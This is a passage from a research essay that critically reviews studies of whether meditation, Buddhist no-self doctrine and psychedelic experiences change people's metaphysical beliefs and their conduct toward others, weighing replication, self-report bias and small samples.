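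Believing that there is no lasting self may make people behave worse in other ways. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) cites earlier studies in which people who felt closer to their future selves cheated less and approved less of unethical behavior. One plausible reason is that the future self bears the guilt, punishment and bad reputation. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) also link a strong connection to the future self with studying, exercising and handling money carefully. So a person who expects to change a lot may pledge more of next year's income to charity and also cheat more today.

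### How well the experiments replicate

Bartels and colleagues replicated their own main result on giving, but nobody outside the original teams appears to have published a direct replication of either paper. The closest independent test was of a later paper, *To Know and to Care* (Bartels and Urminsky, 2015), which reported that reminding people what else they could buy reduces spending mainly when they feel connected to their future selves. In a 2026 replication, Chandler and Kline Struhl found that the reminder reduced spending, but that how connected people felt made no difference to the effect.

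Other evidence is mixed. Bartels and Urminsky mention that Frederick found no correlation in 2002 between people's connection to their future selves and their impatience. *Continuity with Future Selves in Delinquent, Financial, and Health-Related Decision Making*, a University of Bonn dissertation, reports four studies that provided evidence against the idea that short writing tasks reliably change how people think about the future or reduce self-destructive behavior. Most of those tasks aimed to make people more future-oriented, so the results don't directly contradict experiments that made people feel less connected to their future selves, but they suggest that a few minutes of reading or writing has less influence than the early results implied.

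Even if the effect is real, it is probably limited. Molouki's dissertation, *Are Future Selves Really Treated Like Others?* (2017), compared how people share resources with their future selves and with other people. Similarity and need affected both kinds of sharing in much the same way, but Molouki reports, in a passage quoted by Woike and colleagues, that a strong "premium" for the future self remained. People who feel less connected to their future selves evidently still don't treat them as strangers.

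### How the experiments and the survey can both be right

The experiments and the monastic survey tested different beliefs. The experiments made people expect to be less similar to their present selves in the future, while Buddhist doctrine denies that there is a lasting self at all. A participant who reads that her values will change by next year can still think that she will be the same person. In a chapter on identity, Urminsky and Bartels cite this distinction between being similar to a future person and being the *same* person. The Hindus in the survey, for example, expected to change considerably but strongly believed that their core self would stay the same.

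The similarity ratings may also mean different things in the two settings. When an American student gives herself 70 out of 100, she is probably estimating how much her tastes and ambitions will change. A monk who gives himself zero for five years from now is more likely to be stating a doctrine than predicting that he will lose every preference he has. So a small change in the student's estimate could affect her choices more than the monk's much stronger denial affects his.

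The experiments also had lower stakes, since participants decided what to do with a few dollars they might never receive, whereas the medicine question was about staying alive. Someone could be relaxed about next year's bonus because their future self feels remote, and still be terrified of dying.

To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to vary the doctrine people learn and track those people for years. A group of monasteries could draw lots to decide which novices study the no-self texts first and which begin with another subject, such as logic. Researchers would question the novices, lay people from the same villages, and experienced meditators from several Buddhist traditions before the teaching started and every year afterwards. They would record what the novices say about the self and separately measure how strongly they feel that their childhood memories happened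 to *them*.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People accept the doctrine without feeling it | Novices who study it first deny the self more and fear annihilation more, but feel just as continuous as before |
| Only long meditation removes the sense of self | Experienced meditators feel less continuous, fear annihilation less and give more |
| Monastic life or selection is responsible | New novices already differ from lay people, or both groups of novices become equally fearful |
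| The medicine choice was misleading | Monastics are as generous as other people when giving has a real cost |

In the test of generosity, people would need to give up something real, such as an afternoon's work or part of a stipend. Some gifts should be due immediately and others a year later, because only an increase in immediate giving would suggest that people had come to care more about others. Comparing gifts to Buddhists with gifts to outsiders would show how much generosity depends on who benefits.

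Fear is harder to measure, because a novice may learn how a good Buddhist is supposed to answer. *Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users* describes a brain measure that could get around this problem. The brain normally responds when an unexpected face appears in a series, but the researchers' earlier work found that this response weakened sharply when people saw their own face alongside words about death. If the doctrine had changed how novices react to their own mortality, and not just what they say about it, their brain response to their own face alongside such words should be closer to their response to a stranger's face.

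## Meditation training and conduct toward others

The Tibetan monastics were neither calmer about death nor more generous, which is less surprising if Tsongkhapa was right that only years of meditation can remove clinging to a self. Meditation is the obvious next thing to test, and researchers can randomly assign people to a meditation course but not to a monastery.

Meditation includes several practices. In attention practice, a person follows her breath or the sensations in her body, and returns to them when her mind wanders. Most mindfulness courses consist largely of this. In compassion practice, which includes loving-kindness meditation, she deliberately calls up warm feelings toward herself, people she loves and strangers. In insight practice, she looks for a permanent self in her experience and is supposed to discover that there isn't one. *Calmer, Kinder, Wiser* (Furnell, Van Gordon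 and Elander, 2023) similarly sorts mindfulness courses into those that teach only concentration, those that add Buddhist ethics, and those that also add what Buddhists call wisdom.

Only insight practice is meant to change a metaphysical belief. Someone can practice breath meditation or loving-kindness meditation for years and still believe that she has a soul. Even trials that include insight practice rarely measure participants' beliefs about the self, before or after training. According to *Meditation-Induced Self-Boundary Flexibility and Prosociality*, no empirical evidence had yet supported the common assumption that meditators become kinder because their sense of self changes. Most of the trials can therefore show whether meditation changes conduct, but not whether a changed belief is the reason.

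### A seat for a woman on crutches

Condon and colleagues (2013) recruited people in Boston with little or no meditation experience and randomly assigned them to a weekly meditation class or a waiting list. Eight weeks later, each person came to a laboratory, supposedly for tests of cognitive ability, and took the last free chair in a waiting area, where actors sat in the other two. After a minute, another actor came in on crutches, winced, sighed and leaned against the wall, while the seated actors ignored her. Ten of the 20 meditators offered her their chair within two minutes, compared with three of the 19 people on the waiting list.

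The test measured real behavior in a situation where other people's indifference usually discourages helping. The actors did not know the hypothesis or who had meditated. But the result is fragile. An exact test, which suits groups this small, gives $p$ = 0.04, and $p$ would have been 0.08 if one fewer meditator had stood up. Of the 67 people recruited, 26 dropped out before the training ended, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

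One version of the class taught compassion, and the other taught only techniques for steadying and observing the mind, without discussing other people's suffering. Six of the 11 people in the compassion version gave up their seats, as did four of the nine in the attention version. Condon and colleagues inferred that the teacher's talk about kindness was probably not responsible for the extra helping, but a large difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Also, both versions were taught by a Tibetan Buddhist lama who was one of the researchers.

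Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015), in *Mindfulness and Compassion*, replaced the teacher with a phone app that taught participants either mindfulness or cognitive skills for three weeks before they met the woman on crutches. The meditators again gave up their seats more often. This successful replication improved on the original study by giving the comparison group training of its own, although two of the three researchers had also worked on the original.

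### Nine months of training

The ReSource Project, a German study of 332 adults, was much larger and compared different kinds of training. Most of those trained took three modules of three months each. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, each module began with a three-day silent retreat, followed by weekly two-hour classes and daily practice with an app. One module trained attention to the breath and body. Another trained compassion, gratitude and acceptance of difficult emotions. The third trained people to take others' perspectives and observe their own thoughts. This resembles insight practice in some ways but is not the same as teaching that there is no self. Ninety people took the same tests without training.

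In *Distinct mental trainings* (2018), Böckler, Tusche and colleagues combined several tests into one score for altruistic behavior. Participants divided real money with anonymous strangers, chose how much of €50 to give to a charity, and spent resources helping another player through a computer maze. A few questions about imaginary sums also counted toward the score. Separately, participants filled in questionnaires about how kind and helpful they were.

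| Training | Effect on altruistic behavior ($d$) | Effect on self-described kindness ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | not significant | 0.27 |
| Compassion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Perspective-taking | not significant | 0.36 |

The effect of each kind of training is relative to the untrained group. Compassion training had about the same effect on altruistic behavior whether people did that module first or after another one.

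Böckler and colleagues' conclusion that only compassion training made people more altruistic goes a little too far, because one significant effect and two nonsignificant ones do not show that the three differ. The comparison group also had no retreat, classmates or teacher. Böckler and colleagues call for a replication in which the comparison group trains in something other than meditation.

People described themselves as kinder after all three types of training, but changes in their self-ratings were almost uncorrelated with changes in their behavior ($r$ = −0.02). In a trial that used only questionnaires, all three types would have appeared to work.

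### The pooled trials

*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 articles on randomized trials with healthy adults and could pool the results of 16. Overall, meditation improved feelings and behavior toward others, with an effect size of $r$ = 0.26 ($d$ of about 0.54). The improvement was significant for compassion (0.37) and empathy (0.44) but not for aggression (0.11), prejudice (0.11) or feeling connected to others (0.22).

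The paper's best-known finding is that compassion increased only when the comparison group was on a waiting list, and only when one of the study's authors taught the course. The claim about waiting lists is misleading, because the estimated effect on compassion was 0.36 in trials with a waiting list and 0.37 in trials where the comparison group did an activity, such as watching a nature video. The second estimate was less certain, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.78, but that doesn't show that the effect disappeared.

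More worryingly, the effect was 0.42 when an author taught and 0.26 when someone else did or when people followed written or recorded instructions. The effect of 0.26 was not significantly different from either zero or 0.42. Authors may be more committed teachers, but they may also treat the meditators more enthusiastically than the comparison group or make it obvious which answers they hope for.

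The trials had other weaknesses. Kreplin and colleagues rated 61 percent of them as weak and none as strong, and only one checked whether the meditators expected to benefit more than the comparison group did. One article called a result with $p$ = 0.069 "marginally significant" when it favored meditation, and on the next page called another result with the same $p$-value not significant when it didn't. Many of the compassion trials also relied mainly on a scale of *self*-compassion, on which people can score higher without treating others any better.

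Kreplin and colleagues describe an ingenious way to control for expectations. A researcher named Smith wrote a 71-page manual explaining the benefits of a meditation technique he had made up, and gave it to an assistant who did not know it was a placebo. The assistant taught people to sit in a dark room twice a day and think about whatever they liked. Few later trials have controlled for expectations this carefully.

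Other reviews are more favorable. Luberto and colleagues covered 26 trials in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation* and found an effect of 0.45 on outcomes that researchers observed directly. They also found benefits compared with groups that did another activity, which fits the estimates in Kreplin and colleagues' review better than it fits that review's abstract. Berry and colleagues' 2020 review, *Does Mindfulness Training Without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?*, examined attention training in particular. Across 29 studies with 3,100 people, the effect on actual conduct was $g$ = 0.43. Training reliably increased compassionate helping, such as giving up a seat to someone in pain, but not generosity.

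A newer meta-analysis, *Others in Mind* (2023), found a smaller effect of 0.27 across 24 intervention studies, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.45. It also found signs of publication bias, so the true average may be lower still. Courses that included ethical teaching did no better than courses that didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the ReSource result. One possible reason is that such reviews combine courses with very different content and lengths, from a few minutes of recorded instructions to several months of classes.

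The trials as a whole make it likely that meditation training slightly improves conduct toward others on average, mostly soon after training and toward people who are visibly suffering. They provide no evidence that a new belief about the self causes the improvement.

### When meditation makes people less helpful

Even if mindfulness makes people more helpful on average, it can make some people less helpful. In *Minding Your Own Business?*, Poulin and colleagues (2021) compared a short mindfulness exercise with a control exercise among 366 adults. The mindfulness exercise reduced helpfulness in people with a more independent view of themselves, who think first of their own traits and goals. It increased helpfulness in people with a more interdependent view, who think first of their relationships and groups.

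In a second experiment with 325 people, Poulin and colleagues first prompted participants to think of themselves as either independent or interdependent. According to Medical Xpress (2021), mindfulness then made those prompted toward independence 33 percent less likely to volunteer for a charity and those prompted toward interdependence 40 percent more likely. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so this is better evidence than the first experiment that the view of the self made the difference. Poulin suggests that mindfulness strengthens whatever social tendencies a person already has, much as belief in moral truth may strengthen existing moral commitments.

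The second experiment supports the first, but the same team ran both, in the United States, with one brief exercise. A different team, Chen and Jordan (2020), found something similar with longer training. Attention training alone led people low in empathy to donate significantly less than a control group. Adding loving-kindness practice and reflection on how people depend on one another reduced this effect. In the University at Buffalo's *Mindfulness can make you selfish* (2021), Poulin therefore calls mindfulness "a tool, not a prescription".

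Meditation may also do harm by reducing guilt. If focusing on the breath calms unpleasant emotions in general, it should calm guilt too, which may weaken the wish to make amends. Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal's *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2021) tested this idea in eight experiments with over 1,400 people in the United States and Portugal.

The Foster School of Business' *Got Guilt?* describes the first experiment, in which some people wrote about something that made them feel guilty and others wrote about the previous day. They then listened to a recording that guided them through either a mindfulness exercise or a control exercise. Those who had meditated felt less guilty. In a later experiment, people divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday gift for someone they had wronged, a charity for flood victims in Africa, and themselves. The University of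 Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022) reports that those who had meditated gave the wronged person about 17 percent less.

Loving-kindness meditation did not reduce people's desire to make amends. INSEAD Knowledge's *Meditating away guilty conscience* attributes this to the way it relieves stress, which is by increasing love and attention to other people. Relaxation alone is therefore unlikely to be what reduces the desire to make amends.

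Eight experiments are more convincing than one, but a single team ran them all, and dividing imaginary money shows only what people say they would do. They also measured people right after meditating, and someone who feels calmer for an hour may still apologize the next day. These findings still bear on the experiments in which arguments against free will increased self-forgiveness. Because a few minutes of breathing meditation can lower guilt without any argument, a fall in guilt is poor evidence that someone's beliefs have changed.

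In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, Gebauer, Nehrlich and colleagues (2018) questioned the more basic assumption that meditation quiets the ego. They followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four weeks, comparing how people rated themselves just after practicing with how they rated themselves at other times. In both experiments, people had a more inflated view of themselves after practice.

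Gebauer and colleagues explain their results by proposing that practicing any skill makes it more central to a person's identity, and that people tend to overrate themselves on whatever is central to it. A pianist who practices daily comes to care about being a good pianist and to think she is better than most. On this account, someone who practices selflessness may come to think she is unusually selfless. The experiment with meditators repeated the pattern found with yoga students, but an independent replication would be more persuasive. Neither experiment tested whether people with inflated opinions of themselves treated others worse.

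Their result offers one reason why people in the ReSource Project described themselves as kinder after every kind of training. Böckler and colleagues mention another, that people wanted to give a good impression. Both are reasons to discount meditators' own reports of how kind they have become.

### A course with and without teaching about the self

Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2024), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Ethics- Versus Wisdom-Based Mindfulness Practices*, randomly assigned 41 students at a British university in China to one of two eight-week courses that came close to differing only in doctrine. For five weeks, both groups practiced the same attention and ethical exercises. For the last three, one group continued with compassion, joy in other people's happiness, and equanimity, while the other contemplated impermanence, non-attachment, interdependence and no-self.

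Furnell and colleagues invited the students to support charities on a website, first by clicking to give and later by signing petitions. After adjusting for how much each student had clicked, those who had done the no-self exercises signed more petitions ($p$ = 0.003). They also felt more connected to other people. At the end, each student could keep a ticket in a raffle for 1,000 yuan, about $140, or donate it to the World Food Program. The two groups did not differ significantly in this choice. Nor did the no-self group describe themselves as significantly kinder, after adjusting for their answers before the courses diverged.

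The trial therefore found a difference on the easier form of helping but not on the more demanding one. Even the number of petitions was self-reported. Furnell taught both courses himself, an arrangement that worried Kreplin and colleagues, although students in the two groups rated him about equally. The team had not preregistered the trial, and the scale for connectedness to others was not very reliable.

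The closing weeks also covered more than one idea. A student might sign petitions because she has been thinking about how much she depends on farmers and factory workers, while still believing just as firmly that she has a lasting self. Among students who took the no-self course, those who came to feel more connected to others also signed more petitions ($r$ = 0.49), but that feeling is not a belief about what a self is. Furnell and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had stopped believing in a lasting self.

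In *The Moderating Role of Personality*, a later paper apparently on the same trial, Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2025) reported that the no-self course increased self-described kindness most among students high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and insecure ($p$ = 0.021). They tested five personality traits, and this result would not pass a significance threshold corrected for five tests (0.01). The effect is a reasonable hypothesis for a bigger trial to test. That trial should also use real donations and ask people directly what they believe about the self.

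### When losing the self is distressing

These trials lasted weeks or months and mostly involved beginners. People who meditate intensively sometimes report much larger changes in their sense of self. *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* distinguishes losing the narrative self, the story a person tells herself about who she is, from losing the more basic sense of self that comes from the body and the senses. Losing some of the narrative might be a relief, since people whose minds wander a lot tend to be less happy, but losing the basic sense of self could be quite different.

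*The varieties of contemplative experience* (Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 60 Western Buddhist meditators who had had difficult or unexpected experiences, and with meditation teachers and other experts. Some meditators described the boundary between themselves and the world dissolving. Others felt that nobody was in control of their actions, or that they no longer existed. Some welcomed these changes, while others were terrified, and the same person could feel both at different times. Difficulties lasted from days to more than ten years.

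Some of the meditators also lost motivation, which is one form of value instability. They stopped enjoying things they used to enjoy or no longer saw the point of goals they had pursued for years, and some found it hard to work or be with other people. Buddhist teachers may regard a weaker attachment to career and status as progress, but a parent who cannot see why anything matters may also neglect obligations she has under Buddhist ethics.

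The interviews can't show how common these problems are, because Lindahl and colleagues deliberately looked for people with challenging experiences. Many of the 60 people they interviewed had practiced far more intensively than someone who uses an app for ten minutes a day. The interviews also can't establish whether meditation caused the problems, although some people noticed them start or worsen during a retreat.

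Surveys give a better idea of how common harm is in general. Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021) surveyed 434 Americans who had tried meditation, drawn from a sample meant to resemble the national population. About a tenth reported an unwanted effect that had interfered with their daily life. Van Dam and colleagues (2025) found the same for about 9 percent of nearly 900 American meditators. In a closer study of 96 people who had taken eight-week mindfulness courses, Britton and colleagues (2021) found that 37 percent had an effect that made it harder to function, and that between 6 and 14 percent had lasting bad effects. Those lasting effects were associated with dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or the world, and with being constantly on edge.

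These percentages cover every kind of unwanted effect, including anxiety and the return of traumatic memories, so the share who suffered from a loss of self must be smaller. The surveys had no comparison group of similar people who did not meditate, so they can't show how many meditators would have become anxious or detached anyway. Some people take up meditation because they are already struggling. The surveys also don't show how often a changed sense of self disrupts a person's values, or how people in that state treat their families and colleagues.

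## Psychedelic experience, belief and conduct

Some people who meditate intensively report losing the sense of a boundary between themselves and the world. A classic psychedelic can have the same effect within an afternoon. These drugs include LSD, mescaline, psilocybin (from "magic" mushrooms) and DMT (in the South American brew ayahuasca), and they work mainly by stimulating the serotonin 5-HT2A receptor. Researchers can give a psychedelic to some volunteers and a placebo to others, so they should be able to test whether briefly losing the sense of self changes what people believe and how they treat others.

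### Measuring the loss of self

*Learning from boundlessness* (Argyri, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two experiences that often occur together. Ego dissolution is a temporary weakening or loss of the sense of being a separate self, and it can be terrifying. Oceanic boundlessness is a blissful feeling of unity with everything. A common questionnaire on altered states, filled in once the drug has mostly worn off, gives separate scores for oceanic boundlessness and "anxious ego dissolution".

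Researchers also use the Mystical Experience Questionnaire. *Secular Mysticism* traces it to a 1962 experiment in which Walter Pahnke, a Harvard graduate student in theology, gave psilocybin or a placebo to 20 Protestant divinity students while they listened to a chapel sermon. The current version covers feelings of unity, sacredness, escape from time and space, and having learned something true. A high score means that the experience felt like a revelation. Researchers have to ask separately whether the person still believed the revelation a month later.

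### People on their way to a ceremony

In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) recruited people online who were already planning to take a psychedelic at a ceremony, retreat or other guided session, and 866 of them answered questions about their metaphysical beliefs. The researchers sent questionnaires a week before the session, then four weeks and six months after it.

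Participants rated 13 statements about reality and the mind. Answers to nine of them correlated closely enough to form a single scale of "non-physicalist" belief. People who scored high tended to reject physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. They tended to believe in separate realms of existence, a nonphysical mind, or panpsychism, the view that mind is a basic quality of all things, even inanimate ones. Participants also answered questions about fatalism, the belief that fate has already settled the future.

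| Belief | All, 4 weeks | All, 6 months | First-time users, 4 weeks | First-time users, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physicalist beliefs | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Fatalism | 0.25 | not significant | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The figures are $d$ for the change from before the ceremony, among 122 people, 53 of whom had never taken a psychedelic before. Timmermann and colleagues divided the average change by the spread of individual changes, which inflates $d$ when people's answers before and after are strongly correlated, as they were here. On the more usual measure, the shift after six months would be roughly 0.3 standard deviations, about as much as belief in free will falls when people read an argument against it.

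Timmermann and colleagues suggest that non-physicalist beliefs lasted because psychedelic culture is full of them, while fatalism faded because few people in that culture talk about it. But fatalism did last among first-time users, which the explanation doesn't predict.

Most participants who were firm materialists before the ceremony no longer were afterwards. They had moved toward dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate, or toward no clear position. But 37 percent of firm dualists also moved to no clear position. Some of this movement would have happened without the drug, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

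In *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, the philosopher Sjöstedt-Hughes (2023) raises a problem with treating panpsychism as a rival to physicalism. Some philosophers, such as Galen Strawson, think panpsychism is a form of physicalism. If they are right, someone who starts to suspect that plants have minds has not necessarily given up the idea that everything is physical.

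In the survey, people who felt more emotionally in step with the others at the ceremony changed their beliefs more, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they went along with their peers in general. People who already identified with the group before taking the drug felt more in step with the others. This suggests that participants partly picked up beliefs from the people around them. Because there was no comparison group, the survey can't rule out that a weekend with the same people but without the drug might have had some of the same effect.

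A trial in patients with depression compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a standard antidepressant. Thirty patients received two 25 mg doses of psilocybin, and 29 received daily escitalopram plus two doses of psilocybin too small to have much effect. After six weeks, non-physicalist belief had risen in the psilocybin group ($d$ = 0.45) but not significantly in the escitalopram group ($d$ = 0.2). The difference between the two changes was significant only on a one-tailed test ($p$ = 0.041), which counts only evidence in the expected direction. On the usual two-tailed test, $p$ would be about 0.08. Most patients could also probably tell which treatment they had received, and many people associate psychedelics with spirituality, so expectations may have influenced their answers. The trial supports the survey modestly, and less than the paper's phrase "replicated well" suggests.

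### Less change in a larger survey

Retrospective surveys show much larger changes. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, surveyed 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. The share who thought insects were conscious rose from 33 percent before the experience, as they remembered it, to 57 percent afterwards. But the survey included only people who reported a changed belief, and they may have misremembered what they used to think.

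For *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) recruited people who planned to take psilocybin outside a laboratory. They asked about participants' beliefs in advance and did not mention beliefs in the advertisement. The share of participants who called themselves nonbelievers was 24.4 percent before the experience and 25.4 percent two to three months after it. The share who believed in God or some higher reality went from 46.1 to 46.6 percent. In an earlier survey that relied on memory, the share of nonbelievers had apparently fallen from 36 to 13 percent.

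Average agreement with materialism, dualism and idealism (the view that only mind is fundamental) did not change detectably either. Belief in determinism rose slightly ($d$ = 0.12). People also attributed more consciousness to animals, plants and fungi. Their average agreement that some insects can have conscious experiences rose from 0.85 to 1.38 on a scale from −3 to 3. Someone who comes to think an ant can suffer has a new reason not to step on it, but Nayak and colleagues did not ask whether anyone's treatment of animals had changed.

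Only 657 of the 7,989 people who joined the study answered the final questions about religion. If people whose worldview had been transformed were especially keen to report back, this heavy dropout should have made the change look larger than it was, yet the study found hardly any change.

Both surveys' findings may be accurate for their own participants. Everyone in Timmermann and colleagues' survey planned to attend a ceremony or other guided session, while no more than 4 percent of Nayak and colleagues' participants took psilocybin in a ceremony. Most of Nayak and colleagues' participants had also used psychedelics before, so any large change in their beliefs may already have happened. In an exploratory analysis, first-time users did become somewhat less materialist, but they also moved slightly toward atheism. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* cites a survey that found no association between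 psychedelic use and such beliefs among philosophy professors, who have more practice than most people at resisting a persuasive experience.

### Psilocybin for clergy

Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025) studied people who already had strong metaphysical beliefs. In *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*, they randomly assigned clergy who had never taken a psychedelic to receive psilocybin soon or to wait. Six months after screening, the 13 who had received it reported greater improvements in their religious practices, attitudes toward their religion and effectiveness as leaders than the 16 still waiting. Sixteen months after the second dose, 96 percent of the 24 who completed both sessions ranked at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives.

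The comparison relied on the clergy's own reports, and everyone knew who had taken the drug. Their congregations might have disagreed about whether they had become better clergy. According to Pollan's *This is Your Priest on Drugs*, the participants had also chosen to answer an advertisement about "Psilocybin and Sacred Experience". In Religion News Service's *After a decade of controversy, clergy psychedelic study is published*, the religion scholar Gary Laderman doubted that one could generalize from about 25 people, "mostly self-selected liberal Christians".

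An audit by Johns Hopkins, one of the two universities involved, found that two people, one of them a funder, had worked directly on the study without approval. Another funder, whose sponsorship the researchers had not disclosed to the university's ethics board, led the analysis of the interviews and other qualitative material. One of the funds that paid for the study was the successor to an organization dedicated to making "direct experience of the sacred" more widely available. These problems don't mean that the clergy's reports were insincere, but they are a good reason for another team to repeat the study. Even taken at face value, the study mainly suggests that psilocybin can strengthen a commitment people already have.

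### Conduct while the drug is acting

Most laboratory tests of kindness under psychedelics take place within hours of the dose. Pokorny and colleagues (2017) gave 32 healthy volunteers psilocybin and a placebo on different days and showed them photographs of people in emotional situations. According to *Psychedelic Cognition*, psilocybin increased emotional empathy, or how strongly the volunteers felt for the person in the picture. It did not improve cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what that person is feeling. Twenty-four of the volunteers also judged moral dilemmas about whom it is right to sacrifice, and psilocybin did not change their answers.

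Dolder and colleagues (2016) found a similar rise in emotional empathy in two placebo-controlled experiments with LSD, with 24 and 16 participants. Participants on LSD also divided resources more generously with another person.

The evidence on fairness comes from a small study of the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Many people reject very low offers, giving up money to punish the proposer. *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* (Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues, 2018) compared how 19 men responded to unfair offers without any drug and about an hour after an injection of psilocybin. On psilocybin, their odds of rejecting an unfair offer from a person fell by about half.

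Psilocybin may have made the men less bothered by small sums, or less inclined to turn down money, rather than more forgiving. Their odds of rejecting unfair offers from people fell (odds ratio 0.48), but the odds fell even further for offers they believed a computer had generated at random (0.30), and rejecting a computer's offer punishes nobody. The change may therefore not be the decline in retribution that Greene and Cohen hoped brain science would bring, although it resembles one. The men also knew they had taken the drug, and they always played without it first, so practice could have contributed.

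### Conduct weeks or months later

For this question, a drug's effect on kindness is more interesting if it lasts for years than if it lasts for an afternoon. *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression* reports a trial in which patients given psilocybin scored higher than a placebo group on explicit emotional empathy two, eight and 14 days later. The difference was largest on the eighth day ($d$ = 0.66). Two other measures of empathy showed no significant effect. The patients were rating their own concern for people in photographs, which required no sacrifice, and recovery from depression could itself increase a person's concern for others.

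A trial of 89 healthy adults in London gives the clearest comparison of self-reports with test scores. Thirty took 25 mg of psilocybin, 30 took 10 mg and 29 took a placebo. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analyzed participants' ratings of how much their values had changed, from −2 (strongly decreased) to 2 (strongly increased). After 12 weeks, both psilocybin groups reported a greater increase in concern for others than the placebo group, by 0.38 points on the lower dose and 0.51 on the higher.

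In *The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants*, Rucker, Marwood and colleagues (2022) tested the same people before the dose and again eight days and 12 weeks after it. The tests covered empathy, social responsibility and choices about how to divide resources with someone else. They found no meaningful differences between the groups. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues also found no difference in agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness.

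People who had taken psilocybin said they had come to care more about others, but tests that did not ask them to judge their own change showed no sign of it. The values questionnaire made such a result likely because it asked participants how they had changed since the psilocybin experience, and someone who had taken a placebo would have little to report. Meditators in the ReSource Project also described themselves as kinder whether or not their behavior had changed.

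However, the null result is weak evidence against an effect. With 30 people in each group, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. It would probably have missed a lasting effect of 0.3, which would still matter a good deal.

Longer follow-ups are more favorable to psychedelics but rely heavily on participants' own accounts. Sixteen people who took LSD in a Swiss experiment still reported altruistic effects a year later. *Evaluating the Potential Use of Serotonergic Psychedelics in Autism Spectrum Disorder* summarizes a Johns Hopkins trial that compared a very low dose of psilocybin with high doses in 75 volunteers. Six months later, the high-dose groups reported more altruistic and other positive social effects. People from the volunteers' communities also rated the high-dose groups more favorably, which is better evidence than a self-rating.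 But these raters knew the volunteers and may well have heard about their sessions, which could have influenced the ratings.

Everyone in that trial also received support for spiritual practices such as meditation, and one of the two high-dose groups received more of it. That group reported greater altruistic effects than the group that took the same doses with ordinary support. The researchers assigned the extra support at random, so the difference can't come from the drug alone. At least some of what people credit to psilocybin seems to depend on what they do in the following months.

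### Politics, nature and the setting

Nour, Evans and Carhart-Harris (2017) surveyed 893 people and found that those who had used psychedelics more often tended to hold more liberal and less authoritarian views and to feel closer to nature. Psychedelics may not have caused these differences, since authoritarians may be less willing to take illegal drugs.

Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) measured the same attitudes before and after psilocybin treatment for depression in only seven patients. A week after treatment, the patients felt closer to nature and were less authoritarian. The comparison group was seven healthy people who received no treatment, so the study can't separate the effect of psilocybin from that of recovering or of spending time with the research team. Kettner and colleagues (2019) started with 654 people who planned to take a psychedelic and found that participants still felt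 closer to nature two years later. The increase was greater in people who thought natural surroundings had influenced their experience. In the placebo-controlled London trial, people on the higher dose reported more concern for social and planetary values after a week, but by 12 weeks they no longer differed from the placebo group.

Pace and Devenot (2021), in *Right-Wing Psychedelia*, argue that psychedelics amplify the values a person brings to the experience or meets there, rather than promoting any particular politics. They describe far-right enthusiasts who took psychedelics without becoming more tolerant. Groups that did serious harm have also used LSD. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, made its own LSD and gave it to followers during initiations. In Australia, a sect called The Family gave LSD to teenagers it had raised in isolation.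 Charles Manson's followers, who often took LSD, murdered seven people over two nights in August 1969.

These cases refute the idea that dissolving the ego reliably makes people gentle or hard to control, but they can't show how much the drugs contributed. People remember these groups because of their crimes, while thousands of uneventful gatherings have left no record. Other sects have committed terrible acts without drugs, and a leader who can persuade people to take LSD on his instructions already has considerable power over them.

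Experiments offer some support for a weaker version of the argument. *Psychedelic Therapy's Transdiagnostic Effects* describes an experiment in which people rated works of art and then learned what others thought of the works. On LSD, they moved further toward the group's opinion, but only when it was already fairly close to their own. This would be expected if the drug made people more open to influence without making them believe anything they were told. It also fits Timmermann and colleagues' finding about people who felt in sync with their group.

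Researchers also shape the setting in which people take psychedelics. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* notes that in an early psilocybin study at Johns Hopkins, volunteers met the staff for eight hours beforehand and were told that the session could increase their awareness and insight. All of them already took part in religious or spiritual activities, more than half of them daily. Volunteers with this background and preparation were unlikely to report afterwards that life was meaningless.

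The amplification argument is too easy to defend, since its supporters can attribute kindness to a kind setting and cruelty to a cruel one. A proper test would give everyone the same dose and randomly vary the preparation, for example by talking to half of them about compassion and the other half about personal achievement. The Johns Hopkins trial with extra spiritual support comes closest so far. Research on mindfulness is also consistent with the argument, since a short exercise made people more helpful if they had just thought of themselves as interdependent and less helpful if they had thought of themselves as independent.

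### Ego dissolution, belief or neither

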